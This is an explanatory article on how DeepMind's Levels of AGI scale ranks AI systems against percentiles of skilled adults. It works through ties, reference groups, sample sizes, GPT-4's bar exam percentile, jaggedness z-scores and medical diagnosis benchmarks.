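# Percentiles of skilled adults as the performance yardstick in DeepMind's Levels of AGI

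## What does the Levels of AGI scale measure, and against whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The term leaves much unspecified, including which human. In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. Their paper, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), grades a system by how it compares with people at a task and by how many tasks it can do at that standard. At most levels, the comparison is with skilled adults, and the grade depends on what share of them the system outperforms. Lead author Meredith Ringel Morris was then DeepMind's director of human-AI interaction research, and last author Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind and helped popularise the term AGI. A revised version of the paper, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein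 and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024.

Morris and colleagues first reviewed nine earlier definitions, including one that Legg himself had proposed with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues objected that this wording leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". "People" could mean everyone alive, all adults, or only adults who know how to do the task. A translation program that looks brilliant compared with everyone alive may look mediocre compared with adults who know how to translate.

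Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models (the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT) were already AGIs because they could attempt such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough, and that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet an AGI.

### The two dimensions

The Levels of AGI scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with humans. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given performance threshold, so it depends on the threshold chosen. The same chatbot might be general when compared with unskilled people but narrow when compared with experts.

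The scale divides performance into six levels and generality into two columns, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Threshold | Reference group | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing small tasks online) |
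| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | unskilled people | SHRDLU (an early rule-based language program) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile | skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models on short essays and simple coding | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | skilled adults | Grammarly (grammar checking), DALL-E 2 and Imagen (image generation) | not yet achieved |
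| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) | artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

The examples are estimates that Morris and colleagues made in 2023 from published descriptions and their own use of the systems. They warned that unambiguous ratings would need a standard set of tests. DALL-E 2 shows how loose the estimates could be. They rated it Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, although the table calls for a comparison with people who can draw. They did not rate it Virtuoso because it made visible errors, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers. They added that in practice it might only be Competent, since most users could not write the prompts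 that brought out its best work.

### How a percentile works

A system's percentile is the percentage of the reference group, the people it is compared with, who score below it. Suppose an AI system and 200 adults who write fluent English answer the same essay question. If the markers place the system's essay above those of 100 adults, the system is at the 50th percentile and counts as Competent at that task. Beating 180 adults makes it Expert, and beating 198 makes it Virtuoso.

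A system's percentile depends on how ties are counted, and Morris and colleagues do not specify a rule. Suppose the system beats 176 writers, ties with 8 and loses to 16. Counting only the people strictly below it gives 176/200, or the 88th percentile, which is Competent. A common convention counts half of the tied people as below, and that gives (176 + 4)/200, or the 90th percentile, which is Expert. On a test with coarse marks, where many people share a score, the choice of rule can move a system by a whole level.

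A percentile also measures only rank, not how good the people are or how far ahead of them the system is. On an exam that nearly every candidate fails, the 90th percentile may be a failing mark.

### Why only skilled adults count

Levels 2 to 4 rank a system only against adults who have the skill being tested. In the paper's example, English writing, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English.

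Comparing a system only with skilled adults can lower its rating substantially. Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults can translate from Portuguese, and a program translates better than 30 of them and all of the 900 who know no Portuguese. The program is at the 93rd percentile of all 1,000 adults, which rates as Expert, but at the 30th percentile of those who can translate, which is below Competent. The rule removes the credit a system would get for beating people who cannot do the task at all, and it matters most for rare skills. The English example does little to show how much skill a person needs to be included in the comparison.

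The reference group changes at both ends of the scale. This matters little at the top, because a system that beats the best skilled person has normally beaten everyone else as well. It matters more at the bottom, where Level 1 (Emerging) compares a system with an unskilled human and Level 2 compares it with the median skilled adult. Level 1 therefore covers everything in between, so two systems at that level can differ widely in ability. In programming, for example, one might perform like someone who has never written code and the other slightly worse than the median professional programmer.

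### Rating a system that does many things

A narrow system's level depends on its performance on its own task, while a general system must reach its level on most tasks. A Competent AGI must perform at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. It may be Expert, Virtuoso or Superhuman on some tasks and fall below the median on a few. The scale does not average results across tasks, so strong results do not make up for weak ones.

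Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. They left the exact share and the list of tasks open.

DeepMind's researchers applied the rule to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as they stood in September 2023. They judged these chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Level 1, or Emerging AGI, overall. The September 2025 version of the paper keeps these ratings and their 2023 date.

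*Levels of AGI* also suggests that developers publish the full mix of levels a model reaches across tasks in its documentation. This would be more informative for users than the overall label, because they can't tell from "Emerging AGI" that a system writes decent short essays but is unreliable at arithmetic.

### What the baseline offers

Morris and colleagues wanted something like the levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary for self-driving cars. A graded scale lets people describe progress without first agreeing on the point at which AGI arrives. Comparing systems with skilled people also ties each grade to real abilities that people value. The comparison considers only the quality of the work, so it requires no view on how a system works inside or whether it is conscious.

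Older definitions of AGI also correspond to levels on the scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version corresponds to Emerging AGI. "Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as the best match for many existing definitions, including Legg's. It places OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", much higher, at Virtuoso AGI.

They gave no reason for that last placement, which is not obvious. Elsewhere in the paper they expected job displacement to become a serious risk at Expert AGI, as more industries found that machines could substitute for workers. The two statements are compatible if displacement starts at the 90th percentile and covers most work only by the 99th. But an employer deciding whether to replace an average worker might accept performance well below the 90th percentile.

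In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Morris called the scheme a "very practical, empirical definition". It is empirical in form, since each level is a claim that someone could in principle test against human performance. The same article pointed out that the paper offers no way to establish the human skill benchmarks such a test would need.

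### Why 50, 90 and 99?

The paper states the three cut-offs without arguing for them. Morris (2024) lists them again in *Levels of AGI*, a summary written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and also gives no reason. From one cut-off to the next, the share of skilled adults whom the system has yet to outperform falls from a half to a tenth to a hundredth. The cut-offs are also round numbers familiar from school tests, which may be the only reason they were chosen. Cut-offs of 60, 85 and 98 would fit the rest of the paper equally well and would put some systems at different levels.

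Legg has defended at length the more basic decision to measure machines against people. His early research tried to define intelligence without reference to humans, as the ability to do well across every environment a computer could in principle represent, with simpler environments counting for more. But which environments count as simpler depends on the abstract computer used to describe them, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one. Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that human intelligence is a natural way to settle the choice, because it exists, it has plainly changed the world, and a machine that matched it would matter economically.

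In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Legg also explained why the minimum bar for AGI should be what people can typically do. A machine that met only a lower bar would still fail at things we expect of people, and many people would fail to meet a much higher one. This is close to an argument for the 50th percentile, but it concerns typical people, whereas the Competent level (Level 2) uses typical *skilled* people. For a skill that most people lack, such as translating Portuguese, Legg's reasoning therefore supports a lower bar than Level 2. It has no bearing on the choice of the 90th or 99th percentile.

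### Level 4 in DeepMind's safety plan

DeepMind has used the highest of the three percentile cut-offs in its safety planning. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plan for preventing AI from doing severe harm to humanity in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and they took Level 4, the 99th-percentile level, as the kind of system to plan for. They renamed the level from "Virtuoso AGI" to "Exceptional AGI", which they said better captures the capability level. Morris and colleagues adopted the new name in their September 2025 version, and the threshold stayed the same.

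The plan uses Level 4 to set its scope, leaving novel risks from superintelligence for later work. It also defines "short timelines" as the arrival of a Level 4 AGI before the end of the decade, which Shah and colleagues considered plausible. They chose this level partly because Morris and colleagues had named Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence as the stages where many of the most extreme risks were likely to emerge. But they used Level 4 only as an illustration, writing that different harms depend on different capabilities, so no single level marks the point where the dangers begin.

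The two papers disagree about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, although Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both. The 2023 table puts it at Virtuoso, while Shah and colleagues describe it as an early case of superhuman performance because it defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The definition of Level 5 does not settle whether winning one match against the best human counts as outperforming 100% of humans. Later chess programs clearly outperform every human. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, Shah and colleagues put the best program of 2024 at 3643 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. That gap implies that the program would win about 98.8% of the time.

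## Who counts as a skilled adult?

Morris and colleagues give only one example of skilled adults, people who are literate and fluent in English, and it can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, anyone who can do the task at all is skilled, so a person who writes clumsy but readable emails belongs in the same group as a novelist. On the narrow reading, only people who use the skill professionally count, such as journalists and copywriters. The narrow reading changes the median member of the group from an ordinary literate adult to a working professional.

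The English example supports the broad reading, as do two other judgements in the paper: that Competent AGI matches Legg's definition, which concerns typical people, and that job displacement becomes a serious risk at Expert AGI (Level 3). If the group consisted of professionals, a system at the 50th percentile would already match the median worker in most intellectual jobs, and employers would have reason to start replacing people well before Level 3. The prediction makes more sense if the group includes many people who can do the task but couldn't earn a living at it.

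In ordinary usage, though, "skilled" implies more than basic ability. A person who can wire a plug is not a skilled electrician, and someone who hears that a program translates better than half of "skilled adults" will probably picture professional translators.

### How excluding people lowers a percentile

Suppose a system outperforms a fraction P of all adults, and the raters then exclude the lowest-scoring fraction c as unskilled. If the system had beaten everyone they excluded, it still beats P − c out of the 1 − c who remain. Its new percentile, written as a fraction, is therefore:

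(P − c) / (1 − c)

When raters exclude less skilled adults, everyone who outperforms the system stays in the group and makes up a larger share of it. If 10% of adults outperform the system and the raters exclude the bottom half, those same people make up 20% of the adults left.

| Adults excluded as unskilled | System at the 90th percentile of all adults | System at the 99th percentile of all adults |
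|---|---|---|
| none | 90th (Expert) | 99th (Virtuoso) |
| lowest 50% | 80th (Competent) | 98th (Expert) |
| lowest 80% | 50th (Competent) | 95th (Expert) |
| lowest 90% | 0th (below Competent) | 90th (Expert) |

The formula assumes that the raters exclude only the lowest scorers. In practice they would more likely go by a licence or a job title, and some of the people they excluded would outscore the system, just as plenty of amateur photographers are better than some professionals. The formula then gives the lowest percentile the system could have in the remaining group, and the real drop may be smaller.

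### GPT-4's bar exam score

GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, has been ranked against several groups. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it reported a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), an announcement from the university where one of the researchers taught law, also gave the 90th percentile without specifying which candidates the score was compared with. Later models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but the dispute over its percentile still shows how much a percentile depends on the comparison group.

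In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) scored GPT-4 at 297 out of 400 points. It earned 157 out of 200 on multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 on essays and practical writing tasks. Pass marks range from 260 to 273, depending on the state.

The bar exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, so the researchers took theirs from a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups, using OpenAI's slightly different total of 298.

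| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half | Level on the whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th | Expert |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th | Competent |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | Competent |
| Candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th | below Competent |

Even the Expert rating involves some rounding up, since the February chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile and 290 at the 85th.

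February candidates are weaker because most of them already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were resitting the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. About 23% of July candidates nationally are also resitting, so Martínez made a separate estimate for first-time candidates.

No official distribution of first-timers' scores exists, so Martínez estimated one. The average first-timer scores 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so Martínez doubled that figure to get an average total of 287.6. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculated its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The formula is σ = (x − μ)/z, where σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the pass mark's distance from the average in standard deviations, calculated from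 the share of candidates who fail. Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. This removes 31% of first-time test-takers and lowers GPT-4 from the 62nd percentile to the 45th, calculated as (0.62 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31). Martínez's results section also gives the 45th percentile, but the abstract gives the 48th, which the paper's conversion table lists for a score of 300. Both percentiles are below the Competent level.

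These estimates depend on New York's candidates resembling those elsewhere. The figures for each half of the exam also depend on the assumption that anyone who scored below 135 on one half failed the whole exam. Martínez acknowledged that this is implausible, because a high score on one half can make up for a low score on the other, but expected the errors on the two halves to balance out on average. The 15th percentile for the written half is therefore a rough estimate.

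The figure for GPT-4's written work is also the most important one for the narrow reading of "skilled", since drafting is closer to a lawyer's daily work than multiple-choice questions are. The marks behind it are also uncertain. Two members of the original team, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the answers by comparing them with good sample answers released by state bars. Martínez objected that they had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and did not mark blind at first. If their marks were nine points too high, GPT-4's written work would fall below the 5th percentile of those who passed. Katz and colleagues replied in their published paper that they had marked conservatively, and that peers who read a selection of the answers gave equal or higher marks. Martínez accepted that only wildly inaccurate marking could overturn the finding that GPT-4 passed.

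Katz and Bommarito also defended the 90th percentile figure, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and because the chart predated the pandemic, which they suspected had harmed law students' learning. Neither reason addresses the resitters. The July chart Martínez used, from 2018, also predates the pandemic, yet it puts GPT-4 at only the 68th percentile.

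Read broadly, "skilled adults" includes all the candidates, since they have typically completed law school. The July exam is the better guide to their usual standard, and by that measure GPT-4 was Competent at the exam. On the narrow reading, the closest available group is the people who passed, and GPT-4 was below Competent when compared with them. Even this group is an imperfect stand-in for practising lawyers. They are largely new graduates who have just spent months revising, and a lawyer with 20 years' experience might well score lower. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, as Martínez pointed out, so their scores may understate what they could do.

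### Inconsistent comparisons within the scale

DeepMind's researchers did not always use skilled adults as the yardstick, and based DALL-E 2's Expert rating on a comparison with "most people". On the broad reading, nearly everyone belongs in the group, because nearly every adult can draw something. Even then, the comparison doesn't establish an Expert rating, because "most people" could mean 55% and Expert requires 90%. On the narrow reading, the right comparison is with illustrators. If DALL-E 2 drew better than 90% of all adults, and the best fifth of adults counted as skilled, it would be at the 50th percentile of that fifth and rate as Competent.

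"Levels of AGI" uses a much stricter comparison for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It rates AlphaFold Superhuman because the system outperforms the world's top scientists at the task. They are the right comparison group for Level 5, which requires a system to beat everybody. But this means that one of the two ratings is for outperforming the general public and the other is for outperforming leading specialists.

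The gap between Levels 1 and 2 is widest for rare skills because the reference group changes between them. If one adult in a hundred has a skill, the median skilled adult is better at it than 99.5% of all adults, so a system that outperformed 99% of adults would still be only Emerging. Such cases are more common on the narrow reading of "skilled", since most trades employ a small share of the population.

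Morris and colleagues also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. They suggested that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. The same argument applies to a translator who uses translation software. Allowing such tools raises the standard without changing who is in the group, so a system's percentile can fall as the tools improve. On the bar exam, by contrast, Martínez noted that human candidates work without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

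### Rare skills and tasks no human can do

Percentiles become coarse when very few people have a skill. Suppose only 40 people in the world can read a certain ancient script. A program that reads it better than 39 of them is at the 97.5th percentile, which is Expert (Level 3). To reach Virtuoso (Level 4), it has to beat all 40, which also makes it Superhuman (Level 5). With fewer than 100 skilled people, no program can reach Level 4 without also reaching Level 5, and with fewer than ten, the same is true of Level 3. This problem is separate from sampling error, because it remains even if all 40 people take the test.

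Raters could enlarge the group by admitting students of the script, but that would raise the system's percentile without any change in its ability. They could also merge the script with a broader skill, such as reading ancient languages, though the percentile would then describe a different task.

Some tasks have no skilled adults. Morris and colleagues discussed several that a superintelligence might perform, including decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. They reasoned that since people fundamentally cannot do these things, a system that can do them outperforms all humans by definition.

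When a narrow system's task has nobody in the reference group, Levels 2 to 4 have no meaning, and the system is rated Superhuman as soon as it does slightly better than nothing. A program that correctly interpreted one whale call in 20 would outperform every human and still be of little use. For such tasks, a plain success rate would be more informative than a comparison with people.

### Does "human" name a fixed group?

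Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the more basic objection that performance "at the level of a human" has no definite reference point. People differ in their abilities, cultures, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to compare them on, how to combine the results or how much time and equipment to allow. Majumdar adds that even a representative human would be a poor model of general intelligence, because people are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and fail at others that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI. A meaningful claim has to specify the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources available.

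The objection is strong against the bare phrase "human-level" but weaker against a percentile that comes with a named group. "GPT-4 outscored about 62% of first-time bar candidates" is a definite claim, even if the estimate behind it is rough. Morris and colleagues also intended a comparison with people. The criticism does apply to the phrase "skilled adults", which specifies neither a minimum standard of skill nor testing conditions.

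Comparing AI with everyone alive avoids having to decide who counts as skilled. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose this in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* because human baselines often come from whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They start from people's results on existing school and reasoning tests. A language model then estimates what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language. In their example scale, the lowest band contains questions that at least 10% of people could answer, the next 1% to 10%, and the one above that 0.1% to 1%. This scale continues to separate rare abilities that percentiles would bunch together near 100.

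A comparison with the whole world's population includes people who never had a chance to learn the task. Romero and colleagues found that, relative to people, current AI models reach higher levels in knowledge than in other abilities. This may be partly because most people have never studied the subjects tested. A model can look exceptional at organic chemistry on this scale and still know less than a typical chemist.

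Restricting the comparison group to people who have the skill lets a patient or an employer compare the AI with the person who would otherwise do the work. This narrow definition of "skilled adult" is usually better for that purpose, although someone has to decide who counts as skilled at each task. Schooling is a simpler criterion, and DeepMind's researchers later chose it in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most people in such a sample can write an essay, but few can translate Portuguese, so for some tasks the sample would consist mostly of unskilled people.

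## Can a percentile be measured, and do percentiles add up to a level?

Even if everyone agreed on who counts as a skilled adult, testers could rarely test the whole group, and estimating a high percentile takes a large sample. A random group of 20 translators has an 82% chance of containing nobody from the top 1%, so a program that beats all 20 may still be well short of Virtuoso.

### How many people does a percentile need?

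If a fraction p of the reference group falls below a cut-off, the chance that n randomly chosen people all fall below it is pⁿ. The sample has at least a 95% chance of including someone above the cut-off when pⁿ is 0.05 or less.

| Level | Cut-off | Smallest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile | 5 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 29 |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | 299 |

These are also the numbers of people a system has to beat without a loss before testers can be 95% confident of its level. If one person beats the system, the sample needed for Virtuoso rises from 299 to 473.

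If a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the whole group could be better. In a profession of a million people, that is up to 3,000 people. A random sample therefore can't show that a system is Superhuman (Level 5), which requires outperforming everyone. Testers would have to seek out the best people, as chess programmers did when they challenged world champions.

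Results near a cut-off are also hard to interpret. A system that beats 90 people out of 100 could plausibly be between the 82nd and 95th percentiles of the whole group, so it might be Competent or Expert. Testers could be 95% confident that it is Expert only if it beat at least 96 of the 100.

All of this assumes a random sample, but real studies usually rely on people who are available and willing. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to compare models with people reliably.

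*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. Even a developer who followed the standard fully might not publish enough to calculate a percentile. The standard lets developers summarize human performance with an average, which doesn't show how many people the system beat.

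### Ties and perfect scores

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100%, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

Each system therefore outscored 659 of the 666 contestants, or 98.9%, which makes it Expert if testers count only the people strictly below it. If they also count half of the seven people tied with it, the figure is (659 + 3.5)/666, or 99.5%, and the system is Virtuoso. It can't be Superhuman under either rule, because seven people matched it and no higher score exists.

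The contestants are also school pupils. They are among the best young mathematicians in the world, but their results don't show how professional mathematicians would do on the same problems. The 99th percentile of Olympiad contestants is therefore not the 99th percentile of skilled adults that Level 4 describes.

### Estimating a percentile from an average

Testers who don't have everyone's scores can estimate a percentile from the average and the spread. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) did this for two Gemini models in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, which studies jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's strengths and weaknesses relative to people. For each task they calculated a z-score, the measure Martínez used for the bar exam. They subtracted the human average from the model's score and divided the result by the standard deviation of human scores.

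Their example limited z-scores to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme result would not dominate a model's profile. Within those limits, a z-score, unlike a percentile, shows how far a system is ahead of people.

If human scores follow a normal distribution, a z-score also converts into a percentile. The 50th percentile is at z = 0, the 90th at 1.28 and the 99th at 2.33. Morris, Altman and colleagues applied the method to AIME 2025, an invitational mathematics exam for strong US school pupils, and to ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The last two columns below show what their z-scores imply if human scores are normally distributed.

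| Model and test | Model's score | Human average | Standard deviation | z | Percentile | Level implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 13.20 out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 1.99 | 98th | Expert |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 14.25 out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 2.29 | 98.9th | Expert |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 41% | 64.2% | 22.8% | −1.02 | 15th | below Competent |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 0.47 | 68th | Competent |

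Morris, Altman and colleagues presented the figures only as an illustration and did not endorse either test. The levels in the table are even more tentative, because neither comparison group clearly consists of skilled adults.

A test's maximum score can limit the percentile a system reaches, as it does with the ARC-AGI-1 figures. A perfect score gives z = (100 − 64.2)/22.8, or 1.57, which is about the 94th percentile. By this method no system could be Virtuoso at ARC-AGI-1, because the 99th percentile corresponds to a score of 117%. The normal distribution fits poorly near the top, since it implies that about 6% of people score above 100%. Directly counting the people who score lower than the system would avoid the problem. If only one person in 200 had a perfect score, a system with a perfect score would outscore 99.5% of people.

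AIME has a slightly higher ceiling. A perfect 15 is at the 99.4th percentile, so a system can reach Virtuoso, but Gemini 3 Pro's 14.25 falls just short of it. That score is evidently an average over several attempts, because a single attempt can only produce a whole number. Gemini 3 Pro outscored every candidate with 14 or fewer, so a direct count could put it above or below the 99th percentile, depending on how many candidates had a perfect score.

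The two tests also use different reference groups. The researchers treated AIME candidates as experts, but compared the models with the general population on ARC-AGI-1. This choice can account for some of the unevenness in their jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.50 on the index, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro is more even at 0.91. If the general population were the baseline for both tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score on AIME would probably reach the limit of 3, since most adults would solve few of the problems, and its index would rise to about 2.0.

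### Should people be allowed to use tools?

*Levels of AGI* left open whether the people being compared with a model may use tools. Morris, Altman and colleagues assumed that they may not. They called this a simplification, because in practice both people and models will often have calculators, search engines and code generators, which could change their results substantially. DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools.

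Giving people and the AI system the same tools is a fair test of ability, but the realistic alternative to the system may be an accountant who uses a spreadsheet at work whether or not the system has one. Testers should report which comparison they made alongside the percentile, especially when the tools include AI.

### How many tasks is "most"?

Once testers have a percentile for each task, they need a rule for combining the percentiles into one level. Morris and colleagues required a system to reach the level's percentile on "most" tasks. They wrote that passing a majority of a future set of tests would be enough for practical purposes, but they also expected the required share to be a "very high percentage". These two thresholds could be far apart, since a majority could mean only 51%.

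The number of tasks a system must pass to reach a level matters when its abilities are uneven. Suppose a system is at these percentiles on ten tasks: 99.9, 99, 97, 95, 93, 91, 70, 55, 30 and 10. Its level depends on its sixth-best result, 91, if it must pass six tasks, but on its ninth-best, 30, if it must pass nine.

| Share of tasks that must pass | Deciding result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91st percentile | Expert |
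| 70% | 70th percentile | Competent |
| 80% | 55th percentile | Competent |
| 90% | 30th percentile | Emerging |

The system is the same in every row. Morris, Altman and colleagues add another possible rule when they describe a system's AGI level as the "floor" of its general capability, but they don't give a formula for it. If the floor is the weakest result, a single task at the 10th percentile makes this system Emerging, however well it does on the other nine.

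The list of tasks matters as much as the required share. Suppose the system's best task is mathematics, and the testers replace it with 11 narrower mathematical tasks at which the system does equally well. The system is now at or above the 50th percentile on 18 of 20 tasks, so it passes the 90% rule and rises from Emerging to Competent without any improvement. Testers could prevent this by giving each broad ability a fixed weight, but they would have to agree on the abilities and the weights.

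Because of sampling error, a strict rule can also give a borderline system a lower level than it deserves, unless the testers use large samples or allow a margin for error. For example, a system exactly at the 90th percentile on all ten tasks might have an even chance of testing above or below the cut-off on each. If the errors are independent, it has a 38% chance of passing at least six tasks and a 1% chance of passing at least nine.

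### Would a person qualify?

A "Competent" AGI would have a far wider range of skills than anyone alive, even though it sounds like the equal of an ordinary person. On a long list of specialised tasks, it would have to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming and the median lawyer at legal drafting. A person who took the same tests would be unskilled at most of them and would probably rate as Emerging.

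Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be below 100%, but even a 90% requirement is far too strict for a person if most of the tasks are professional skills. A person would have a much better chance of being Competent if the list were made up of things that most adults can do, such as following a story or planning a journey.

Morris, Altman and colleagues compare models with groups of people partly because nobody is equally good at everything. They take the human average separately for each task, which gives a usable baseline, but the "human" it describes is a composite of many people. A system can fall short of that composite on several tasks and still be more capable overall than any one person.

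### Is two columns enough for generality?

*Levels of AGI* sorts systems into two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how narrow or general it is. They proposed six grades, from G.0 (a system that can do nothing) to G.5 (one that can do every human cognitive task).

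Their scale separates systems that the two columns would group together. They put AlphaGo at G.1 because it plays only Go, and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2 because driving involves a family of related tasks. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3, the level for systems that work across several different domains. A system must work across most human cognitive domains to reach G.4.

This describes breadth better, but the grades aren't tied to percentiles. A system reaches G.4 when it can "successfully operate" in most domains, and someone still has to decide what counts as success. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same grade, G.3, although they considered Claude more capable in other respects. A simple alternative would be to report the share of tasks on which a system reaches each level. The system in the ten-task example would be at least Competent on 80%, at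 least Expert on 60% and at least Virtuoso on 20%. Readers wouldn't have to accept anyone's definition of "most", though the figures would still depend on the list of tasks.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, made a related objection to definitions of AGI that only require a system to outperform humans at cognitive tasks. Such definitions specify neither the tests nor how to combine the results, so whoever makes the claim can choose tasks that favour the system. Aguilera Briones judged *Levels of AGI* less harshly, giving it a high mark for explicitly requiring breadth but only partial marks for testability and for its human standard, because it has no ready-made set of tests and its use of percentiles needs more detail. These marks are one researcher's judgement, and Aguilera Briones acknowledged that independent raters had not yet applied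 the method.

### What can be said of systems in late 2026?

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, provides an unusually direct comparison between AI systems and skilled adults. It turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. One language model supplies the requested information from the case file, and another scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or above counting as correct.

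Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to do next. In the 2025 study, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly when paired with OpenAI's o3 model, while experienced generalist doctors averaged 20%. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced newer results in October 2026, alongside a paper in Science. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, puts MAI-DxO's new score on the journal cases at 83%. Doctors averaged 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

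These averages set a lower limit on the system's percentile but don't give the percentile itself. If 43% of the doctors had scored 83% or more, they would have brought the group's average to about 36% even if everyone else had scored zero. So at most about 43% of them can have matched the system, and it must have outscored at least 57%. The same calculation works for the other averages, provided that each doctor counts equally.

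| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors' average | Lowest possible percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, no reference materials | 83% | 22% | 73rd |
| Journal cases, with textbooks and search | 83% | 36% | 57th |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 41st |

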